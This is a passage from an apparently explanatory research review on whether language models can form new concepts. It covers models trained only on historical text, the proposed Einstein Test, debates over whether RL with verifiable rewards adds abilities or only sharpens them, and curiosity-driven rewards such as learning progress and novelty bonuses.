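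In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, operations that undo each other. It may, but ciphers and subtraction were familiar long before 1930, and with 100 attempts a model could also find the answer by copying the program and changing one character more or less at random. A longer program with several operations to reverse in the right order would be a better test.

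They also suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but they don't report trying this.

Models trained on old text have given odd answers when asked directly about modern things. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) asked Talkie for a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a modern image format, and it replied that somebody had generated one in 1860. A smaller model in *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), trained on text from 1800 to 1875, described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". A model of classical Chinese in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) explained artificial intelligence with Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma. These answers are fluent but wrong, and they are weak evidence about whether models can form new concepts,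 because nobody could work out what a computer is from the word alone. A fair test has to supply observations or examples that the new concept would explain.

### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but Talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. 张 reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly. Luo and colleagues used questions about events that a modern model had learned about to measure this leakage. By their more generous standard, Talkie's conversational version showed real knowledge of 53% of 719 events up to its cutoff and 0.9% (about nine) of 1,025 later ones.

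Luo and colleagues also trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens from before 1914, and traced some of its leaks. Libraries often file a series under the year it began. An annual report on mineral resources that started in 1882 therefore passed the filter, including a volume that mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789, brought in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A physics journal founded in the 1880s could bring in relativity in the same way, and a test based on political events might not reveal that leak.

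Modern software is another source of leaks. The most accurate programs for transcribing scanned pages are AI models, which Levine and colleagues found sometimes insert modern facts. Teaching an old-text model to hold a conversation usually involves a modern model too. Levine's team took its first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude to judge Talkie's answers and to take part in practice conversations. After this process, an earlier version of Talkie wrote in lists, like a modern website. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions by training on answers that modern models had written freely.

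TypewriterLM avoids most of this. Luo and colleagues took its fine-tuning answers from old documents and rejected any that used words absent from the source passage, apart from a short list of common grammatical words. This makes leaks less likely during fine-tuning but can't remove those that entered during pretraining.

### The Einstein Test

Demis Hassabis suggested an ambitious version of these experiments at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses a version with a 1901 cutoff and special relativity as the goal. The article predicts that the model would fail because a model evaluates new ideas by the standards of its old training text, and so would look for a solution that keeps absolute time.

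A cutoff of 1906 would test Zahavy's argument better than one of 1911. Einstein published the insight behind the elevator thought experiment in 1907, so a thorough collection of physics up to 1911 would include it, though the model would still have to take the large step from there to curved space and time.

In May 2026, five researchers published a more detailed proposal, which they call the Einstein Test. It would work as follows:

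1. Developers submit their system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, and assembles all the knowledge available before it.
3. Testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, taking care not to point to the facts that later turned out to be crucial.
4. The system may ask for experiments. A team of experts supplies the result of any experiment that was possible in that period, and the system can design its own way around any that wasn't.
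5. The system passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The second step makes it harder for developers to tune a system for one famous discovery. The third is the weak point, because the people who write the problem description know the answer, and any description has to leave things out. The fourth gives the system a way to check its ideas as it goes, which GPT-1900 didn't have. The researchers haven't decided how much time a system should get or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

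They also set a very high bar. Almost every physicist alive in 1905 failed to discover special relativity, yet all of them had been forming concepts since early childhood. A system could fail the Einstein Test and still satisfy the formation claim by producing more ordinary but useful ideas.

An easier target is a new result that doesn't need a new concept. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes models trained to write chemical formulas for materials with specified properties. A formula counts as a discovery if it exactly matches one in a test set from after the model's cutoff. The paper argues that a model's capacity for discovery depends mainly on how many facts appear only once in its training data, and the researchers tested this by varying that number. A model could do well on this task by recombining familiar elements, so a good score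 would be better evidence for the recombination view of new ideas than for the model having formed a concept like angular momentum.

### What a result would mean when old text is scarce

GPT-1900 was trained on 22 billion tokens, about one seven-hundredth of a modern training set of 15 trillion. Little of the old text is physics. In TypewriterLM's training data, scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of the tokens. Much of the important physics of 1900 was written in German, and these models trained mainly on English. As a result, they are much less capable than modern models, even on questions about the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, Talkie's conversational version scored 23 on knowledge and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.

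If such a model fails, that is therefore weak evidence against the formation claim, and even weaker evidence against the sufficiency claim, which is about current methods at much larger scale. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be a big improvement, but it would still be years behind the models whose abilities people are arguing about.

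Critics like Benson-Tilsen reply, reasonably, that needing far more text than a person could read is itself the defect. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 50 years, far less than GPT-1900's training text, and Einstein managed with even less. But Einstein also had decades of experience of moving, falling and handling objects, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model's problem is the learning method or the kind of data.

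The old-text model's failures would be easier to interpret if researchers also trained a model of the same size on the same amount of recent text, including textbooks on relativity. If the recent-text model couldn't solve relativity problems either, the old-text model's failure would show only that both were too weak. If the recent-text model could solve them but the old-text model never found the theory, even with the right observations in its prompt, that would be evidence of a gap between learning a concept from explanations and forming it without them.

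A clean success would be much more informative than a failure, because a single case is enough to show that something is possible. If a model trained only on text from before 1905 derived special relativity from ordinary descriptions of the puzzles of the time, and then used it to predict something that wasn't in its training data, the claim that language models are structurally incapable of such a discovery would be very hard to defend. A success from a small model would be best, because leaked passages would be easier to rule out. Larger collections of text make better models, but Luo and colleagues expect leaks to become harder to control as the collections grow. Researchers will therefore have to check the training data of more capable historical models more carefully for the answer.

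Success at rediscovery would also help to explain a lack of new theories. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that a system might find known theories that researchers withheld from it, or simple laws in invented worlds, and still make no comparable contribution to present-day physics. The obstacle might then be the physics itself, because the remaining theories could be too complicated to find or too expensive to test.

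## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacks

A model can't learn how to make a discovery from text written before that discovery. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) might help, because it can reward a correct solution that nobody has written down. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives language models new abilities, as trial and error did for AlphaZero, or only makes them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally, which researchers call sharpening.

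### How one training step works

Most of the experiments on this question use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of RLVR that compares each answer to a problem with the average of its group. With a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an answer's advantage is:

A = (r − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing answer has −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a rarer success counts for more. Training applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, so a useless step in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the crucial one. This tends to average out over many groups, because useless steps also appear in failing answers.

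The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. With eight answers per group, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will succeed in about one group in 125, and one that solves it once in a million attempts will succeed in about one in 125,000. But training on easier problems changes the same weights, so the model may later solve a problem that gives no signal now. The dispute is largely about how much ability a model can gain this way.

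### Measuring ability over many attempts

A higher score on single attempts can't distinguish new abilities from sharpening, since both would raise it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for a set of problems is the average over all of them. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is about 99%. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving one problem on any attempt and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@256 falls to 50%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 35 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for somebody who wants one good answer, but somebody who can check hundreds of answers automatically may do better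 with the base model.

Researchers estimate pass@k by sampling n answers, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the probability that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct one. This probability is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if one of four sampled answers is correct, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

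### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the largest with 32 billion. The tests ranged from grade-school word problems to the AIME, a difficult American competition for high-school students. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. For programming and for problems that include pictures, they started from models that had already had some fine-tuning.

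The curves all had a similar shape. The trained model was ahead at k = 1, but the gap closed as k grew, and the base model usually overtook it somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, 450 steps of training on competition problems raised pass@1 on new problems from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%, a net loss of about 43 of the 821 test problems.

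The trained model also solved almost no problems that its base model couldn't. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 23 before reinforcement learning and 19 afterward, and all 19 were among the original 23.

A base model could sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, which would inflate its score at large k. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the hardest grade-school math problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had correct reasoning. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

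This is strong evidence that, for these models and tests, RLVR mostly made existing abilities more reliable, but weaker evidence that it takes abilities away. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the same competition problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the algorithms scored slightly above the base model. They also concluded that the trained models' lines of reasoning already existed in the base models, partly because a base model gave high probabilities to a trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

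By contrast, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model beat its base model at every k after distillation, which means training on answers from a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. So a network of that size could learn better methods of reasoning than RLVR had produced.

Yue and colleagues suggest that the reason is the number of possible answers. A Go player has at most a few hundred moves to choose from, while a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens at every step of a long answer. Random search would almost never reach a correct proof, so RLVR depends on pretraining to make plausible attempts likely. Relying on those attempts may also keep the search close to what the model can already do.

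### Tasks that the base model fails

A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues published ProRL (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning". They argued that longer training could enable a model to solve some problems that its base model failed even with many attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report that ProRL showed this on tasks where the base model performed poorly, especially two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They add that evidence for new abilities often comes from models trained on large, mixed sets of problems, which makes it hard to tell how a model acquired a new strategy.

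They therefore built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots that carry colored tape. They invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept only tapes that contained a given sequence of colors. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

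Ordinary RLVR made no progress, as the mathematics of the method predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This improved the programs, but full solutions remained very rare. When they switched back to rewarding only full solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains such jumps mathematically. Until a model can produce correct long answers fairly often, it learns mainly from uninformative lucky guesses, but once its success rate becomes noticeable, it rises quickly.

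Sun and colleagues' result is good evidence that RLVR can take a model from almost no success to mastery. But the model needed extra help from people who knew how to measure partial progress, and such help didn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the rate of full solutions stayed at zero despite partial credit. In another experiment, practice on pattern-matching puzzles prepared a model for the color-sequence puzzles, but equally difficult practice on comparing numbers did not.

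The researchers also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Afterward, it could often combine skills it had practiced separately, such as handling several balls and handling several containers, with 60–70% success on some combinations. But it almost never solved cases that needed a new kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path forever. To find those, the model would have to notice something that stays the same while the ball moves, which is close to what physicists do when they identify a conserved quantity such as angular momentum.

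### Combining known skills

If most new ideas are recombinations of old ones, the important question is whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that transform strings of characters, then used RL on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to work out combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual operations. Training on the same data by next-token prediction had none of these effects.

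The model did need practice at combining functions. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues reported that RL on the individual functions alone made the model good at each one but not at combining them. This may explain the results of *OMEGA* (2025), which trained models on separate mathematical skills but on no problems that needed two at once. The models usually mastered each skill but failed when a problem needed both.

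Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where even practice at combining skills wasn't enough. Their model could already solve short arithmetic problems written in unfamiliar symbols. RL on chains of three to five such problems produced no improvement unless supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two. When it had, RL extended the skill to longer chains.

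In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main experiment, RL mostly taught the model which of its methods to use, and they saw no new methods emerge. Some problems gave a starting number and a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One copy of the model had learned only to work forward, and RL left its accuracy on longer problems at about 60%. A copy that had learned only to work backward reached about 50%. A third copy had learned both methods but chose between them at random, and RL raised its accuracy to over 95%.

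Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tried to explain why such studies disagree. Qu argues that the effect of RL depends on whether the model can already carry out each step and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it can do both, RL makes those solutions more frequent. If it knows the steps but hardly ever joins them correctly, it needs help combining them, such as easier problems or worked examples. If it lacks some of the steps, it has to learn those too.

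Qu tested this on strings of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Doing both in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then into 53451. Three small models learned the operations separately, then trained by RL on sequences of two to four. These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights:

| Training before RL | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
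|---|---|---|
| Single operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Plus 100 worked sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Plus 300 worked sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

In the top row, the model could perform either operation perfectly but never produced a whole solution for RL to reward. Another model, Google's Gemma 3, also solved none of the test problems before RL, which raised its pass@1 to 48%. Qu later found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. So RL can work even when successes are very rare, and a model that solves no test problems may still solve some training problems it can learn from.

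Some of Qu's models saw the second operation only inside worked sequences. After 300 of these, the models could use the operation in some complete solutions but still failed almost every time when asked to perform it on its own. A skill that works only in familiar contexts is not very reusable, so correct complete solutions are poor evidence that a model has a concept.

### Problems just beyond the model's reach

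Qu's results are consistent with an earlier experiment that controlled all of the models' training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. RL on problems in that range raised pass@1 on them but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model only sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed.

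Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the dispute have been testing different kinds of task. Pretraining data already covers standard mathematics tests well, so a base model given hundreds of attempts solves most of the problems that the RL-trained model can solve. RL can add more on problems that are slightly too hard for the base model.

But RL couldn't carry the models' skills over to a second context, such as a school rather than a zoo, unless pretraining had included enough simple problems set there. The researchers varied how many it included. With none, or with 0.1% of the data, RL failed. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

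The order of training may matter too. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied RL to a model with a billion weights at different points in its pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised its pass@1 on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at that stage failed. RL also raised pass@32 when applied directly to the base model, but lowered it when supervised fine-tuning came first. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning causes the narrowing that others blamed on RL.

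This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments, and the base models still caught up with the RL-trained versions at large k. They often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to do so, so a test that stops at 32 could miss it.

### Shortcuts that become reusable

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) describe the closest of these experiments to concept formation in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small transformer on invented rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time would exceed this limit on 40% of the training problems, and the hardest test problems were longer still.

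On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. At first, RL mainly made the model better at applying the original rules. Later the model began to combine rules into valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". It discovered more and more of these shortcuts and reused them on other problems.

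The model's shortcuts are much like chunking in people. It had practiced only the individual steps, and the reward depended on the format and final letter, so nobody had shown it the shortcuts. Imitating its own successful answers worked less well than GRPO, because some of those answers included invalid shortcuts that the model then copied. GRPO also learns from failed answers, where invalid shortcuts were more common.

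Pretraining still made a large difference. Models learned valid shortcuts more readily if their pretraining data included long runs of shortening steps. Data with the same proportion of shortening steps helped much less if those steps occurred in succession less often.

In the string experiment, each shortcut applied to one fixed sequence of letters, so the model might have memorized many useful replacements. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that simplified logical circuits. Invented symbols stood for the logical operations, and the model first learned to remove one operation at a time. After RL, it applied two shortcuts correctly in all 42 test circuits that called for them, even though the variable names were new. It also learned to remove a part of the circuit that always comes out false, and did so correctly in seven of nine circuits, although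 neither the examples nor the RL problems had required this third shortcut.

This meets much of the working definition of a concept, since the model grouped different cases and used what they had in common to solve new ones. But Qwen had probably read about logical simplification during pretraining and may have recognized it behind the invented symbols. The token limit also made the problems hard, so the base model's failures don't show that it couldn't have solved them with a higher limit. RL taught it a more compact way of doing something it could already do in small steps, which is useful but a smaller advance than opening a new field.

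### What pass@k can't show about concepts

Yue and colleagues' curves don't rule out that RL adds new concepts, because pass@k measures answers, and different internal representations can produce the same answers. Suppose a base model solves 2% of problems about children jumping onto merry-go-rounds, sometimes by recalling a similar exercise and sometimes by trying a formula at random. After RL, it solves 90%. The pass@k curve would be the same whether training favored one method that was already there or formed a single representation of angular momentum that the model now uses in every case.

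There is also no sharp line between an ability a base model lacks and one it hardly ever shows. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. Even a program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular 20-token solution about once in 10^100 attempts. If RL raised the probability of a proof from one in a trillion to one in two, that would still count as sharpening under a strict definition, but in practice the model would have gained the ability to prove the theorem.

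Pass@k at large k can rise after RL because the model learned a better format, a shorter method, or a new combination of skills it already had, so a rise doesn't prove that the model learned a new concept. Researchers could test this more directly by removing a concept from the pretraining data, training the model by RL on problems where the concept helps, and looking for a representation of the concept before and after RL. They would then check whether the model used that representation on a different kind of problem.

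Even if RL only sharpens, the formation claim could still be true, because it concerns current training as a whole. Pretraining might supply the ability to produce new ideas occasionally, and RL might make the good ones more common. Sharpening would be a more serious problem for the sufficiency claim if it also made a system stop trying unusual ideas. That may be avoidable, since *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that a bonus for unusual answers prevented the usual loss at large k.

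### From small open models to frontier systems

The largest model in Yue and colleagues' study had 32 billion weights, and many of the controlled experiments used models with less than a tenth as many. The training was also short. Yue and colleagues used 2,000 problems and 450 steps in their experiment with competition problems, and they left open whether a model trained with RL on a larger scale would eventually overtake its base model. Leading AI companies probably use far more RL, on many more kinds of task.

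There is some evidence that RL can teach models of different sizes to combine skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained by RL on pairs of problems joined together did better on chains of three than models trained on the original problems. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. But larger models don't necessarily gain more from RL. Bansal and colleagues found that a model with 4 billion weights started with higher scores on harder mathematics problems than one with 1 billion, but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining increased its gain from RL much more than increasing its size did.

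A frontier model's base version has seen far more text than smaller models have, so it should know more of the steps that a difficult solution needs. That could let RL reach problems on which smaller models would never get a reward. The base model may also already solve more problems occasionally, which would make RL look even more like sharpening on ordinary tests. Both could be true, because a model can sharpen what it knows in one area while learning new combinations in another.

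The new mathematical results of 2026 show that frontier systems can solve problems that no person had solved, but they don't show which stage of training made this possible. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the companies generally don't release the base versions of their best models. The companies could test this by taking theorems that a finished system recently proved, sampling its base model thousands of times on them, and checking the reasoning as well as the conclusions. The theorems would have to be newer than either model's training data, so that neither could have memorized the proofs.

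## Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning and its results in language models

RLVR doesn't reward a model for learning a concept that helps with none of the training problems. Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning adds an intrinsic reward based on the agent's own surprise or learning. This steers the agent toward situations it predicts badly with its current concepts, where a better concept would help most.

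The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made the best-known case for curiosity-driven reinforcement learning in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). He argued that a network that compresses its observations will form reusable internal symbols for whatever keeps recurring, such as daylight. Supporters of text prediction make the same argument, but Schmidhuber also wanted artificial systems to choose what data to collect, as scientists do when they choose experiments. A language model can't do this during pretraining because it is trained on the data it is given.

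An agent that chooses its own data can make a rarely useful concept worth learning. The concept of angular momentum would seldom help a model predict text by writers who had never thought of it, but an agent that chose to experiment with spinning wheels could find it useful every few seconds. Curiosity only changes which data the agent gets, though, and its learning algorithm still has to form the concept.

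### Four ways to compute the reward

The simplest intrinsic reward is the agent's prediction error, also called surprisal:

reward = −log p_old(what happened)

This is the pretraining loss applied to events, with p_old as the probability that the agent's model gave to the event beforehand.

Learning progress rewards the improvement instead:

reward = log p_new(what happened) − log p_old(what happened)

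The new probability comes from the model after it has learned from the event. If the probability rises from 1/4 to 1/2, the reward is 1 bit.

Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works:

reward = KL(new beliefs || old beliefs)

Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two theories about what stays constant when a child jumps onto a spinning merry-go-round, the merry-go-round's kinetic energy or the total angular momentum. The theories predict different speeds, so one accurate measurement identifies the correct theory and earns the agent 1 bit. An experiment earns nothing if both theories predict the same result.

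Schmidhuber's compression progress applies to everything the agent has observed so far:

reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

C is the number of bits a model needs to encode the history. If a new idea reduces C from 10,000 to 9,400, the reward is 600, even if the latest observation was unsurprising. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery. His example is the law of gravity, a short formula that simplifies the records of many falling objects.

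By Schmidhuber's account, he first based curiosity rewards on prediction error in 1990 and switched to improvements in prediction in 1991, and a version based on information gain followed in 1995. In a 1997 system, two programs proposed experiments and bet against each other on the results, so each could earn reward by finding a regularity the other had missed.

Even prediction error can work well as a curiosity reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used it as the only reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. Without training on the game score, one version of the agent outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks earns reward because it leaves complicated patterns that are hard to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar opening screen. Random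 play is a low standard, however. Burda and colleagues also suggest that a curiosity reward can exploit game designers' skill at leading players from one new situation to the next.

### The noisy TV problem

Suppose an agent can either watch a screen of random dots or experiment with a machine that follows a learnable rule. Its prediction errors might look like this:

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
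|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen: error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Screen: fall in error since the last visit | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine: error | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Machine: fall in error since the last visit | – | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the reward is prediction error, four visits to the screen give a total of 4.0 and four visits to the machine give 2.0. The screen keeps giving 1.0 per visit indefinitely, so the agent learns to sit and watch it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. If the reward is learning progress, the screen gives nothing on average and the machine gives 0.9. Once the agent has mastered the machine, neither gives any reward, so the agent does better to look for something else to learn. A dark room gives no reward either, because the agent can already predict it perfectly.

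Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, proved a formula that explains the trap:

expected prediction error = expected information gain + entropy of the noise

A screen of 1,000 dots, each black or white at random, has 1,000 bits of entropy. The agent would therefore earn a reward of 1,000 bits every time it looked at the screen, though it would learn nothing. It would earn only 1 bit from the merry-go-round experiment, and only the first time.

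Researchers tested curiosity rewards in Mastermind, a game in which a player guesses a hidden code of colored pegs and learns how many pegs are right. In the ordinary game, agents trained on prediction error did about as well as agents trained on the other rewards. In a noisy version, pegs of one color changed at random before scoring. There, agents trained on prediction error did worse than random guessers, while agents trained on learning progress still did well.

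Their method is also relevant to the dispute over frozen weights. Measuring learning progress normally means retraining a network after each observation, which takes a lot of computation. Elmoznino and colleagues instead used a small transformer with frozen weights. It had been trained on random games and could work out a new code from the moves in its context. One of their rewards measured how much better the transformer predicted later feedback when an observation was in its context than when that observation was masked.

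This reward approaches information gain over a long series of trials if each trial is independent of the previous result, as in Mastermind. But there is also a proof that when actions change later situations, no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions equals information gain in every environment. In-context learning can therefore guide some kinds of experiment, but this method has no such guarantee for an agent moving through an ordinary world.

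Another solution is to estimate how much error will remain after training and subtract it from the current error. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a second network to make this estimate. In a simulated grid that mixed learnable and random events, its agent built a more accurate world model than agents rewarded for prediction error or for visiting rarely seen places.

All these corrections have trouble with regularities that are real but hard to find. Schmidhuber points out that the digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, though a short program can produce all of them. A learner that can't find the program makes no progress on either π or the noisy screen, so it gets the same reward for both. Progress can also come suddenly after a long delay. The network that learned division modulo 97 trained for tens of thousands of steps with almost no improvement on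 new problems, and an agent seeking quick learning progress would probably have moved on before the improvement came.

Schmidhuber presents general relativity as an example of compression progress because it explained many deviations from Newton's predictions. But Zahavy argues that physicists knew of hardly any when Einstein began, so the immediate reward would have been small. Later observations, such as the bending of starlight near the sun, supported the theory, but an agent would have needed a reason to look for them. Information gain provides one only if the agent already has a hypothesis that predicts something unusual there. If an agent has two theories and both are wrong, it can choose the experiment that best distinguishes them, but its learning algorithm still has to produce a better one.

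### Rewarding unusual answers

Researchers who apply these rewards to language models have to decide what counts as new to a model already trained on so much text. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) groups six methods by whether they measure novelty for each token or over a whole answer.

One of the six is Curiosity-Driven Exploration, which Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) describe in *CDE*. They first tried converting answers into vectors and rewarding those in regions the model had rarely visited. Most answers landed in the same few regions, so counting visits was of little use. They then tried two other bonuses.

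The first rewards answers that the model itself considers unlikely:

bonus = −(1/T) × Σ log π(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π is the probability the model assigns to each one. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the bonus would be 0.11. If every token had a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.69. Training scales the bonus and adds it to the checker's reward, with a cap so that the bonus can't turn a penalty into a reward. An unlikely correct answer therefore gets the largest reward, and a confident wrong answer gets the heaviest penalty.

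The second bonus is for PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a component called the critic estimates the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads, trained each on a different sample of the data, and used the standard deviation of their estimates as the bonus. For example, if four heads estimate 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the bonus before scaling is about 0.35, and it is zero when all the estimates are the same.

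They trained a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems and tested it on four sets of competition-style problems:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Pass@16 on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| GRPO with the bonus for unlikely answers | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 36.0% |
| PPO with 16 critic heads | 48.6% | 41.9% |

The base model averaged 9.2%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. With the first bonus, the model solved about two more AIME 2024 problems within 16 attempts.

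The bonus for unlikely answers also helped the model stay more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Under ordinary GRPO, it gradually became equally confident in both.

When Dai and colleagues kept this bonus at full strength throughout training, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without it. The best schedule started with a strong bonus and later removed it abruptly. The noisy TV problem may explain this. Burda and colleagues had warned that an agent controlling a source of randomness can reward itself without making progress, and a language model can always produce unlikely text. The cap and the schedule limit this effect, but the bonus still can't distinguish an original method from an odd choice of words.

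### Rewarding unfamiliar activations

Tuyls and colleagues looked for novelty in the model's activations instead of its word probabilities. They averaged the last layer's activations over an answer to get a vector h, and scored it against the vectors of other answers:

novelty = hᵀM⁻¹h, where M = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + h₂h₂ᵀ + …

I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. For example, if λ is 1 and two earlier answers both have the vector (1, 0), another answer with that vector scores 1/3, while one with the vector (0, 1) scores 1.

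The first test of the formula involved no training. A model wrote many answers, and the formula selected a varied subset to check. This usually reduced the number of checks needed to find a correct answer, especially for strong models and hard questions, but it made some weak models do worse.

In a trial with protein sequences, varied selection reduced the average number of checks needed to find a plausible one from 240.3 to 6.7. A sequence counted as plausible if a structure-prediction program gave it high scores, and the trial included no laboratory tests. Varied selection could be valuable where each experiment is expensive, but in this trial it only chose among sequences the protein model had already generated.

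Tuyls and colleagues then added a version of the score to the reward in GRPO and trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. On AIME 2024, it did as well with 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model with 256. To test whether the new model had gone beyond sharpening, they sampled an answer to each question in a mathematics test from the base model and both trained models, then calculated how likely the base model was to write each answer. The ordinary GRPO model's answers tended to be more likely than the base model's own, and the exploring model's tended to be less likely.

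This is good evidence that the bonus did more than make the model's most likely answers even more likely. It is weaker evidence of new ideas, because the bonus rewards answers that differ from one another, and an improbable answer may contain a familiar argument in unusual words or an unusual order. The bonus also depends on the model's existing representations. If the network represents two methods of proof in nearly the same way, the formula counts them as nearly the same answer, even if a mathematician would consider them very different. And because Tuyls and colleagues compared each answer only with others from the same round of sampling, the model could receive the bonus repeatedly for the same unusual approach.

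### Training without a reward

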